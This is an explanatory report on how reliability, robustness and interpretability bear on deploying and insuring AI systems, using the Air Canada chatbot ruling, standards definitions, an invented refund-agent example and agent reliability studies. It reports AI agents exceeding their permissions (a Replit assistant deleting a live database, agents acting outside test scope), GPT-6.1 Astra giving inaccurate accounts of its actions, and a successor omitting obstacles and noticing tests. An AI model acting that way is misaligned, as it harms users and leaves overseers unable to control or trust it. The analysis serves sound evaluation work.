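# Robustness, interpretability and reliability as conditions for deploying and insuring AI systems

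## What robustness, interpretability and reliability mean

Engineers, regulators and insurers examine the robustness, interpretability and reliability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system when they decide whether it is fit for use. Reliability is how dependably a system performs its intended function over a stated period and under stated conditions. Robustness is how well performance holds when inputs, tools or surroundings change, or when someone attacks the system. Interpretability is how far a person can understand why a system produced an output, well enough to check or predict it. The decision matters because a firm may have to pay for what its AI system tells customers.

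### A wrong answer about a fare

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's mistake. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares, and it replied that a passenger who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the reply linked to another page of the site where the airline ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets, flew, applied for the refund and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot.

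Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline is responsible for everything on its website. He found negligent misrepresentation because the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and carelessly gave untrue information, and Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. As Business Law Today points out, this is not a court decision, so its weight as legal authority is limited.

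The case is more useful for raising three questions: how often does the system err, what makes it err more, and can anyone tell why? The decision answers none of them, and Rivers did not need the answers, because one screenshot of one reply was enough to settle liability. The record holds no count of other passengers who asked the same thing, and no test of whether rewording the question would have produced the right answer. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about what kind of system the chatbot was. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, class the incident as primarily a failure of provenance and service reliability. That may well be right, but the tribunal's record is not enough to confirm it. Someone at the airline deciding whether to switch the chatbot on would have wanted all three answers, and so would an insurer asked to cover the cost of its mistakes.

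### Where the definitions disagree

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter on what makes a system trustworthy, takes over an international standard's definition of reliability: an item's ability "to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". The last two phrases do most of the work. "The chatbot is reliable" has no content until someone adds which customers, which questions and how many months. Engineers call the users, inputs, tools and conditions for which a claim is made the operating envelope. Pan and colleagues ask for two more things before a reliability claim counts as valid, a definition of failure and documented evidence, and they treat the evidence as good only while the conditions stay materially the same.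 (A revision of the framework is under way. The changes that NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists in its notice concern references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, and leave these definitions alone.)

For robustness NIST again borrows the international wording, a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", and adds that a robust system should also keep harm to people low in settings its makers did not expect. This definition is little disputed, but sources differ on how to classify robustness. NIST discusses it under the heading "valid and reliable". The international standards bodies ISO and IEC make it a sub-characteristic of reliability in their quality model for AI systems, as ISO/IEC (2023) note in a standard on neural networks. ISO/IEC (2024) do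 the same in their guidance on evaluating AI systems, where robustness sits alongside availability, fault tolerance and recoverability. Yet ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), the vocabulary from which NIST took its definitions, lists reliability and robustness at the same level, and has separate entries for reliability in systems and in cybersecurity. The AI Principles of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, group robustness with security and safety and give reliability no principle of its own.

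Anyone who treats robustness as part of reliability can include it in a single reliability score, but a good result in ordinary conditions will then offset a bad one in changed conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes robustness one of four parts of reliability and computes an overall average, though it also advises practitioners to look at the separate measures.

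The texts also differ on whether robustness covers attacks. Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out and study natural variation and accidental faults. Pan and colleagues include adversarial conditions in the operating envelope. NIST covers attacks mainly under a separate heading, "secure and resilient". A supplier can therefore truthfully call a system robust on the basis of tests that included no attacks, so a buyer has to ask what the system is robust against.

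Interpretability has the least settled meaning of the three terms. NIST uses transparency for what happened in the system, explainability for how the system reached a decision, and interpretability for why it reached that decision and what the decision means to the user. The ISO/IEC vocabulary has two entries for transparency but includes neither interpretability nor explainability among its characteristics. In the quality model, *ISO/IEC 25059*, transparency means communicating adequate information about the system to stakeholders, and it is listed under "interaction capability" next to the user's ability to intervene. ISO/IEC (2025) later published a specification with both explainability and interpretability in its title. The OECD pairs transparency with explainability in one principle. The choice of term affects what a firm must do to meet a requirement. An airline could be transparent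 by publishing a full account of its chatbot's purpose, supplier and training data, even if nobody on its staff could say why the chatbot told Moffatt 90 days.

This section defines interpretability in practical terms, as understanding good enough to check or predict an output. Rivers's decision can be checked in this way. He set out the fares line by line, and adding them up reveals two $10 errors. The two tickets come to $1,640.36, not $1,630.36, and the reduced outbound fare comes to $464.23, not $474.23. On his own figures, the damages should have been $670.88. An outside reader can find and correct the errors, and see that the finding of liability does not depend on them, because the decision shows the working that actually produced the award.

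That second condition is easy to overlook, because an explanation of why a system gave an output may be false. An explanation is faithful if it reports what in fact drove the output. Pan and colleagues contrast generative models with older expert systems, which ran on rules that people wrote and anyone could inspect. They point out that a generative model produces a trace of intermediate steps that can be unfaithful to the process behind the answer, even when the answer is right. If Moffatt had asked the chatbot why it said 90 days, a fluent reply would not have shown what produced that answer.

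### One property without the others

Three invented systems show how far apart the properties can lie.

The first example is a neural network that reads printed parcel labels in one warehouse under fixed lighting. It misreads almost none in a year, so it is reliable under those conditions. When the owner moves it to a building with daylight, it makes many more errors, so it is not robust. It is also not interpretable, because no engineer can tell which features of the image it had been relying on.

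The second is an opaque AI agent, that is, a system that plans and takes actions through software tools with limited human review. It completes 30% of its tasks correctly, and still 30% when users rephrase their requests. Rabanser and colleagues score robustness as a ratio,

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy under changed conditions}}{\text{accuracy under normal conditions}},\ 1\right)$$

so this agent gets a perfect 1. A rival that falls from 95% to 76% gets 0.8. The first agent is the more robust, and no sensible firm would choose it, since the rival does far better even on its bad days. The ratio is a reasonable measure of what it is meant to measure. It just has to travel with the baseline.

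The last system is a single rule that approves a damage claim if and only if the customer's message contains the word "damaged". Its outputs are all easy to predict, but it wrongly refuses a customer who writes "cracked" instead, and anyone who learns the rule can get a false claim approved by including the word "damaged".

Accuracy is a fourth, separate property. ISO/IEC defines it as the closeness of results to the true or accepted values, and in practice it usually means the share of right answers on a test set. Two agents might each handle nine in ten orders correctly, but one always fails on orders paid for with a gift card, while the other fails at random. A firm can send gift-card orders to its staff and use the first agent with some confidence, but it can't predict which orders to keep from the second. Rabanser and colleagues point out that average accuracy does not distinguish between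 these patterns of failure, or between a formatting error and a deleted file. NIST adds that accuracy and robustness can conflict, and counts "accurate but opaque and uninterpretable systems" among the undesirable ones.

Pan and colleagues take the separation further than most. They count a correct answer that follows invalid reasoning as a failure, and they count it as a success when a system notices a gap in its reasoning and passes the case to a person. A plain accuracy score would count the first as correct and give the second no credit. But to count failures of reasoning, someone must be able to read the reasoning and trust that it is faithful, so nobody can fully measure reliability in this sense without a good deal of interpretability. Anyone with a record of outcomes can measure reliability on the narrower definition, which covers only what the system does.

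### The terms that insurers use

An insurance policy moves the cost of uncertain losses from the policyholder to an insurer in return for a price called the premium. The limit is the most the insurer will pay. The retention is the part of a loss that the policyholder bears before the insurer pays. An exclusion is a clause that removes a cause or kind of loss from the cover. In underwriting, the insurer assesses a risk and decides whether to cover it and on what terms.

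An airline whose policy had a retention of $10,000 and a limit of $1 million (both figures invented) would pay Moffatt's $812.02 itself. If 100 passengers received the same wrong answer and each won the same sum, the total would be $81,202. If the policy wording treated these as 100 separate claims, each would fall below the retention and the insurer would pay nothing. If it treated them as one event, the insurer would pay $71,202, although the chatbot's behaviour would be the same. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states more generally that actual cover depends on the executed wording, the jurisdiction and the facts, along with retentions, exclusions and sublimits, which are lower caps on particular kinds of loss.

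In 1982, Baruch Berliner set out the classic criteria for judging how well a risk suits insurance. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a study for the insurers' research body the Geneva Association, applies a nine-criterion version of them to generative AI.

| Criterion | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Randomness of loss | Does the loss happen by chance, and not by design or as a certainty? |
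| Maximum possible loss | Could the insurer survive the worst case? |
| Average loss | Is a typical loss of a size that the insurer can estimate and bear? |
| Loss frequency | Do losses occur often enough, among similar policyholders, to give a rate? |
| Information asymmetry | Can the insurer find out roughly what the policyholder knows about the risk? |
| Adequate premium | Is there a price that covers the losses and that customers will pay? |
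| Acceptable limits | Will the insurer offer a limit high enough to be worth buying? |
| Public policy | Does the cover fit with what society accepts? |
| Legal permissibility | Does the law allow the cover, and is the law clear enough to write it? |

Information asymmetry causes two problems for insurers. A firm whose system is likely to fail has more reason to buy insurance than a firm with a sound one (adverse selection), and a firm that has bought insurance has less reason to look after its system (moral hazard).

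Sources differ on this list. Leung and colleagues count eight criteria in Berliner, with a single entry for public policy where Jia and colleagues list policy and law separately. They then use six criteria of their own, including the independence of losses, which is not in the table. This criterion matters a good deal for AI because insurance works by pooling risks whose losses mostly do not happen together, and a fault in one widely used model could produce claims from many policyholders at once. Insurers call this accumulation risk.

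### The claim

This report examines the claim that reliability, robustness and interpretability decide whether an AI system is acceptable to deploy and insure. The claim is appealing partly because the three properties are close to the opposites of some of the operational risks that Jia and colleagues list for generative AI: unreliability and algorithmic error, "black-box issues" and malicious attacks. The properties also seem relevant to Berliner's criteria for insurability. A measured failure rate gives insurers a starting point for estimating loss frequency. Robustness affects whether failures stay isolated or occur together when conditions change. If outsiders can understand a system, the policyholder has less of an information advantage over the insurer.

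A hypothetical retailer wants an AI agent to decide its customers' refund requests. On a strong reading of the claim, knowing how reliable, robust and interpretable the agent is gives the retailer and its insurer enough information to decide whether to use it and on what terms to cover it. On a weaker reading, they need to know all three and other things as well.

NIST's position counts against the strong reading, because it would base the decision to deploy on an assessment of all its characteristics of trustworthiness, which include safety, privacy and fairness, and on the costs and benefits in the particular setting. The weaker reading conflicts with the view of Frank Schmid, chief technology officer of the reinsurer Gen Re, whom Jia and colleagues quote. He accepts that the inner workings of generative AI are not understood but thinks people can validate its applications by the predictive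 benefit they provide. If he is right, insurers could do without much of the interpretability and lose little.

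## Stating what the system must do and what counts as failure

Even someone who judges an AI system purely by its benefits, as Schmid proposes, must say beforehand which results would count against it. Pan and colleagues say a valid claim needs a failure definition, an operating envelope and evidence, which form the corners of their "reliability triangle". Their figures on self-driving cars show why a failure rate needs all three.

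Between December 2017 and November 2019, companies testing self-driving cars on California's public roads reported every "disengagement", or exit from autonomous mode. Waymo reported 224 and Zoox 58, but Waymo drove much farther. Per 1,000 miles, Waymo had 0.083 disengagements and Zoox had 0.593, about seven times as many. Disengagements are also an imperfect definition of failure, because they need not involve a crash and they exclude dangerous behavior during which nobody took over. The rates were measured on California roads and should not be applied to other conditions, such as winter driving in Minneapolis.

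### The refund agent

The retailer's refund agent and all the figures about it are invented. The agent handles 200,000 requests a year. Before launch, the retailer tests it on 3,000 realistic cases. It gets 60 refunds wrong and never discloses one customer's data to another.

Pan and colleagues advise engineers to prepare a "reliability case", a written argument that a system is fit for a stated use, before giving the system more autonomy. The retailer's case, under headings close to theirs, might look like this.

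| Heading | Refund agent (invented) |
|---|---|
| Intended function | Decide each request under the written refund policy, then pay, refuse or pass it to staff |
| Operating envelope | Logged-in customers writing in English about their own online orders; refunds of up to $500; tools to look up orders, pay refunds and send replies; some customers who lie or try to manipulate the agent |
| Ordinary failure | A wrong refund: one that the agent pays, refuses or miscalculates against the policy, or that a customer loses through its wrong advice. Average cost $60 |
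| Severe failure | Any disclosure of another customer's data. Cost $5,000 |
| Evidence | 3,000 realistic cases on the version due to go live: 60 wrong refunds, no disclosure |
| Monitoring | Weekly counts of both failures, each divided by the number of requests |
| Limits | A change to the model, instructions, policy or tools cancels the evidence for whatever it affects |

The agent got 60 test cases wrong, or 2%. At that rate it would make 4,000 wrong refunds a year, at a cost of $240,000. But the 2% depends on how the table defines failure. Suppose the agent refused a valid request in 20 of the 60 cases. A retailer that counted only money wrongly paid out would report 40 failures, or 1.3%, for the same behaviour.

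Passing a case to staff does not count as a failure here, in keeping with Pan and colleagues' rule. An agent that passed every case to staff would therefore record no failures but save no work, so the retailer also has to track the share of cases the agent hands over.

### Listing the failures before they happen

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an old engineering method for finding the ways a system can fail before it does. The retailer's engineers start by listing the agent's parts (the language model, the store of policy documents, the order database, the payment tool and the staff queue) and the points where they connect. For each one, they ask how it could fail, what would cause the failure, and how it would affect the customer and the retailer. They write down which signal would reveal the failure and which control would prevent it or limit the damage. Then they build the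 controls and test again.

The connections between a system's parts deserve as much attention as the parts themselves. Pan and colleagues describe a failure in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The technician does the wrong thing even though no single part seems to have broken.

Pan and colleagues sort failures into four levels so that engineers do not look only at the model. Level 1 covers technical components, such as a model that misreads the policy. Level 2 covers the operating loop, in which the agent looks something up, decides, acts and checks. If a payment tool times out and the agent tries again without checking whether the money went through, it has failed at this level even if its reasoning about the refund was correct. Level 3 covers conduct, which includes whether the agent stayed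 within its permissions and reported its actions honestly.

Level 4 is the network of agents and the people who govern it. Suppose the retailer adds a second agent to check the refund agent's decisions, and the checker also errs on 2% of cases. If the two err independently, both will be wrong on 0.04% of requests, or 80 a year. If they run on the same model and err on the same cases, the checker will catch none of the refund agent's 4,000 errors a year. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and they warn against multiplying failure rates as if each agent were a separate safeguard.

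| What goes wrong | Level | Likely cause | Signal | Control | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent applies an old refund rule | 1 | Store still holds the previous policy | Errors on a fixed set of known cases | Retrieval of the current version only | Ordinary |
| Agent pays a refund twice | 2 | Retry after a timeout | Two payments on one order | Payment tool rejects a repeat | Ordinary |
| Agent sends a customer someone else's order details | 3 | Agent can search all orders | Account in the reply differs from the login | Lookup limited to the logged-in account | Severe |
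| Checking agent approves a wrong refund | 4 | Both agents use one model | Staff audits find errors that both missed | Staff check a random sample | Ordinary |

A bad incident usually involves failures at several levels. A customer might receive another person's details because the lookup returned the wrong record (level 1), the agent skipped the check on whose record it was (level 2) and sent the details without authority (level 3), and nobody had the job of reading the alerts (level 4). A control at any one of these points could have stopped the disclosure.

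### Why severe failures need a limit of their own

Traditional FMEA ranks failures by scoring each from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplying the scores. A disclosure with scores of 10, 1 and 4 comes to 40. A wrong refund with scores of 3, 7 and 2 comes to 42, so the engineers would fix the refunds first.

Comparing costs gives a similar result. The retailer's agent makes 4,000 wrong refunds a year and, we assume, no disclosures. A rival makes 2,000 wrong refunds and 24 disclosures. Each agent's errors cost $240,000 a year, but the rival is more accurate, handling 99% of requests correctly against 98%.

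Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because violations are a "tail phenomenon" that an average would obscure, and they treat any worsening as a hard constraint. Their separate safety score is one minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. This score still averages across severities, so an agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks gets 0.99, the same as one that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks. The weights also vary rather little for the retailer's purposes, since the worst violation counts four times as much as the mildest, whereas a disclosure costs the retailer about 83 times as much as a wrong refund. A separate limit for each severity class avoids both problems. Aviation already works this way. Rabanser and colleagues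 cite the US regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and good performance on other flights can't offset a failure to meet it.

If $5,000 is the full cost of a disclosure, a large retailer should be indifferent between the two agents, but that figure is the least certain number in the example. The retailer can reverse most wrong refunds but can't recall a disclosure, and one faulty lookup may produce hundreds of disclosures in an afternoon. Pan and colleagues think such heavy tails are common in AI agents, where most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. A separate limit protects the retailer if $5,000 is too low.

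### Autonomy and the release thresholds

How strict the specification must be also depends on what the agent may do without approval. A 2% error rate mostly wastes staff time if the agent only drafts decisions, but it costs $240,000 if the agent pays refunds itself. Pan and colleagues would therefore start with tasks that a person confirms, and restrict irreversible actions until the controls have proved reliable in real use. Confirmation is a limited safeguard, though, because with about 550 requests a day and 98% of the drafts correct, staff will soon approve them without reading closely.

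The gate also has to be outside the agent. Rabanser and colleagues describe how an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it. A payment tool that rejects any refund above $500 enforces that limit even if the model ignores an instruction to stay within it.

Before anyone runs the 3,000 cases, the retailer writes down its thresholds (invented, like the rest):

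- Wrong refunds may not exceed 3% of requests. At full volume this allows 6,000 a year, costing $360,000.
- Disclosures may not exceed one in 100,000 requests, which is two a year, costing $10,000. A single disclosure in the test stops the release.

The agent meets the limit on wrong refunds, but the absence of disclosures in the test is much weaker evidence that it meets the limit on disclosures. An agent ten times worse than that limit, disclosing data once in 10,000 requests, would on average do so 0.3 times in the test and 20 times in a year, so it would probably pass too (the section on measuring reliability works out the statistical bound). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of the company's models, similarly warns that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". To get other evidence on disclosures, the retailer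 can restrict the lookup tool to the logged-in customer's orders and then try to bypass that restriction. Until it has done so, any reply that contains order details should need staff approval before it is sent.

### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

Firms sometimes refuse to release a system on grounds like these. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the launch, planned for October, of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for long tasks with little human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, or on telling users what it had done. In tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of its actions, according to Mint's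 *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

Yet the model had improved at completing complex tasks and gave up less often, as Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports. A score based on finished tasks would probably have favoured releasing it. OpenAI held it back because of its conduct, which is level 3 in Pan and colleagues' scheme. Jain said that the balance is hard to strike. An agent that persists when it meets an obstacle can also exceed its permissions.

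Rai, Mint and Digital Trends don't report a pass mark or a failure rate, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI had set the pass mark before it saw the results.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had just resumed training its most capable systems after a pause, with their internet access cut off. The pause followed a separate incident, which according to Mint did not involve GPT-6.1 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety findings. The new model performed about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, the version already on the market, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

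Honest reporting was one of the two grounds for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, so the new model's lapses in it need explaining. They may be milder, or OpenAI may have weighed them differently this time. A published threshold would have settled the question. The same findings include more signs that the model recognises when it is being tested. This weakens the evidence from testing, since a model that notices a test may behave differently in use.

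### Common mistakes

A test can't be marked reliably if the intended use is vague. If the retailer had written only "help customers with refunds", two markers reading the same transcript could disagree about whether the agent failed when it politely gave a customer the wrong deadline and the customer missed the refund. The retailer's table avoids this by counting such an answer as a wrong refund. Air Canada had to pay compensation for a similar answer.

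It is hard to spot when thresholds were set after the results were known, because the finished document looks the same. Once a test has shown a 2% failure rate, a 3% limit can seem sensible, and a manager who had hoped for 1% can find reasons to accept it. Having someone date and sign the thresholds before the test prevents this, as long as anyone who changes them later has to give a reason in writing.

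Evidence can also come from a system that differs from the one the firm will deploy. Pan and colleagues accept only results for the exact configuration to be deployed, and they want the firm to document any change of model, prompt, policy, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects (a later section covers changes after launch). Even if the agent is the same, the test environment may differ. If the retailer's engineers had protected privacy by building a test database that held only one customer's orders at a time, the agent would have finished all 3,000 cases without a disclosure, because there would have been no other customer's data to disclose.

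## Measuring reliability

The refund agent's 2% failure rate comes from running each of the 3,000 test cases once (all figures about the retailer are invented). The rate doesn't show whether the same 60 cases would fail on a second run, or how far the agent's true failure rate might be from 2%.

### Two agents that are right nine times in ten

One of the two agents discussed earlier always fails on gift-card orders, here a tenth of the total, and the other has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any order. If each agent attempts the same randomly chosen order five times, the gift-card agent gets all five right unless the order is a gift-card order, so its chance of five successes is 0.90. The random agent has to succeed five times in a row, so its chance is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

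Pan and colleagues recommend reporting this "all-of-k" figure, where k is the number of runs. Pan and colleagues regard mean task success on its own as the least informative kind of evidence, partly because it hides how failures depend on one another. Rabanser and colleagues measure the same difference with a score they call outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds on task $t$ in a share $p_t$ of its runs, and there are $T$ tasks, then

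$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t - 1)^2$$

A task that always succeeds or always fails contributes 1, and a task that succeeds half the time contributes 0.

| Measure | Gift-card agent | Random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Five successes in five runs | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.64 |

With only five runs per task, the score overstates the random agent's consistency. By luck, the agent succeeds in all five runs on 59% of orders, which then look perfectly consistent, and its measured score would average about 0.71. An agent that fails every run of every task also scores 1, so the consistency score is of little use without the success rate.

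Real agents fall between these extremes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 did on tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The retailer can find out which pattern it has by running the 60 failed cases five more times each. If the agent has a 2% chance of failing on any case, about six of the 300 reruns will fail. If nearly all the reruns fail, the cause is systematic, perhaps an outdated policy document, and the engineers can look for it. Random failures are harder to fix and easier to exploit. If the agent pays an invalid claim one time in fifty, a dishonest customer who submits the claim ten times has an 18% chance of getting the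 money. Two honest customers in identical circumstances may also get different decisions, which Rabanser and colleagues think could expose a firm to legal liability.

### Which answers to doubt

Random failures would matter less if the agent could tell staff which of its decisions were shaky. Suppose it attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to each one. Calibration is the agreement between that stated confidence and how often the agent is right. To measure it, an evaluator sorts the decisions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence, $\bar{c}_b$, with its share of right answers, $\bar{y}_b$. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of decisions in each bin:

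$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b \rvert$$

If the agent is right on only 70% of the decisions it makes with 90% confidence, the gap for that bin is 0.2.

Discrimination is the ability to separate right decisions from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right decision has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Perfect separation gives 1 and guesswork gives 0.5. The Brier score is the average of $(c-y)^2$, where $c$ is the confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and poor calibration or discrimination raises the score.

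Suppose the refund agent reports a confidence of 0.98 on every request and is right 98% of the time. Its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence never varies. Its Brier score is $0.98 \times 0.02^2 + 0.02 \times 0.98^2$, or about 0.02, close to the perfect score of 0. Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's predictability solely as 1 minus its Brier score. This agent would score 0.98 for predictability, even though its confidence figures give staff no idea which requests to check. An agent that makes very few errors will do well on this measure almost regardless of how informative its confidence figures are, so a buyer should also ask for the AUROC.

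Discrimination matters most for selective prediction, in which a system decides the cases it is confident about and hands the rest to a person. Suppose the refund agent hands over the 10% of requests it is least confident about, which would be 300 of the 3,000 test cases and 20,000 requests a year. If the confidence figures carry no information, those 300 cases contain about six of the 60 errors, and the agent still errs on 2% of the rest. If the figures are good, the 300 might contain 45 of the errors, leaving 15 in the other 2,700 cases, an error rate of 0.6%. Wrong refunds would then fall from 4,000 a year to 1,000, assuming that staff make no mistakes. At $60 a wrong refund, this saves $180,000 a year, so the arrangement saves money overall if staff can decide a request for less than $9, compared with $1.20 when the confidence figures are uninformative.

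The published results closest to this use are discouraging. Rabanser and colleagues tested selective prediction on simulated airline customers who wanted refunds and changed bookings. For most models, using confidence figures to choose which cases to hand over worked no better than choosing at random. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 did modestly better. Results on more general research tasks were somewhat more encouraging. The team obtained the confidence figures by asking each agent to rate its answer from 0 to 100 after it had finished. A retailer would have to ask before issuing a refund, and the ratings might differ then.

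### How much 3,000 tests can show

Even a perfectly run test is a sample. A common way to put a 95% interval around the 2% (the Wilson interval) is to keep every true rate $p$ that is compatible with the result, meaning every $p$ for which

$$\lvert 0.02 - p \rvert \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{3000}}$$

The solutions range from about 1.6% to 2.6%. At 200,000 requests a year, that is between 3,100 and 5,100 wrong refunds, costing roughly $187,000 to $308,000. The upper end is about 0.4 percentage points below the retailer's limit of 3%, so the agent passes.

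Disclosures of another customer's data need a different calculation, because the test found none. If the agent discloses data on a share $p$ of requests, the chance of $n$ tests in a row without a disclosure is $(1-p)^n$. The upper bound on $p$ is the rate at which a clean result would be just 5% likely:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

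Under the rule of three, if a system completes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. For 3,000 clean tests the bound is 0.1%, or 200 disclosures a year. At $5,000 each, they would cost $1 million, about four times as much as all the wrong refunds.

| Disclosures a year to rule out | Rate | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| More than 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
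| More than 10 | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 |
| More than 2 (the retailer's limit) | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

The bound is the highest rate that remains plausible after the test. The true rate may well be far lower, but 3,000 cases are too few to show that. To verify the limit by sampling alone, the retailer would need as many test cases as it gets real requests in eighteen months. Ruling out more than ten disclosures a year would take about 60,000 cases if the test allowed no disclosures, and about 95,000 if it allowed one.

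The calculation also assumes that the cases resemble real requests and that their results are independent. Running the same 3,000 cases twenty times gives 60,000 runs, but if no two customers in the test share an address, the repeats won't reveal that the agent mixes up customers who do. Pan and colleagues suggest accelerated testing, in which engineers concentrate on the conditions most likely to cause severe failures. This finds faults sooner but doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary traffic, because the cases are deliberately unusual.

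Failures often come in clusters, as the UK AI Security Institute found in July 2026. It reviewed 122 runs of AI agents in cyber tests and found 19 cases in which an agent had acted outside the scope of the test. The cases occurred in only 10 of the runs, and most of them belonged to one sustained line of activity by one agent, Anthropic's Mythos 5. So neither the ratio of cases to runs (16%) nor the share of runs with at least one case (8%) is a sound estimate of how often a new run would go wrong.

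Clustering can also make chance variation look like a trend. Pan and colleagues fitted a line to Waymo's monthly disengagements per mile and found a decline of about 2% a month. The decline was borderline significant if the events were independent, but the counts varied about twice as much as independence would predict. Once the analysis allowed for that, the trend was indistinguishable from zero. If the refund agent's errors clustered to the same degree, the 3,000 cases would carry about as much information as 1,500 independent ones, and the interval for wrong refunds would widen to roughly 1.4% to 2.8%, still under the limit but much closer to it.

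### What Rabanser and colleagues found

Rabanser and colleagues presented their results at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each agent attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. It also attempted 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, the customer service simulation mentioned above. τ-bench has 50 airline tasks, but the team left out 24 in which other researchers had found errors. Every agent attempted every task five times. Where the provider allowed it, the team set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero.

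Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only a little, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and a barely visible one on GAIA. Consistency was the weak point, since agents often failed on another attempt at a task they could solve. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The authors suspect that larger models vary more from run to run because they know more ways to attempt a task.

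Calibration improved noticeably, most of all in the Claude models. But in the customer service results in the appendix, from τ-bench, every agent was severely overconfident, and only the newer Claude models improved, and only modestly. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but it started so low that selective prediction still mostly failed there. On GAIA, discrimination stagnated or got worse in some of the latest models. The newest models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is the kind of error the retailer has to worry about.

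Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability may come from how the overall score is calculated. It averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Two of the three robustness measures (discussed in the next section), for tool faults and for changes in data formats, were already near their maximum for most models. That leaves two ninths of the overall score with almost no room to rise. Outcome consistency can also fall as an agent improves. If an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0. Some of the inconsistency on a hard benchmark may therefore be a by-product of progress, though it is still a problem for a firm that has to rely on the agent.

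The paper lists several limitations. Its two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and each was run with a single scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. An AI model judged the safety violations, which introduces errors of its own. The choice of measures is partly subjective. Setting the temperature to zero may also make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that maximise accuracy. One might add that τ-bench is small enough for a single task to account for almost 4% of the score.

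A faulty answer key can also make an agent that is confident and right look overconfident. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by the same team, reports that predictability improved for almost every agent once the team removed the τ-bench tasks with grading errors. This matters to the retailer because its agent makes so few mistakes. If the staff who marked the 3,000 cases got 1% of them wrong, they would have mismarked 30 cases, half as many as the agent's 60 supposed errors.

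*New Paper*, the team's announcement of an earlier version, calls the findings tentative and suggests that they help explain why AI agents have changed the economy only gradually. That version covered 14 models, none released after late 2025. The central finding held when the team added models from 2026, such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-6 Astra came out too late to be included.

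### Tasks that agents complete half the time

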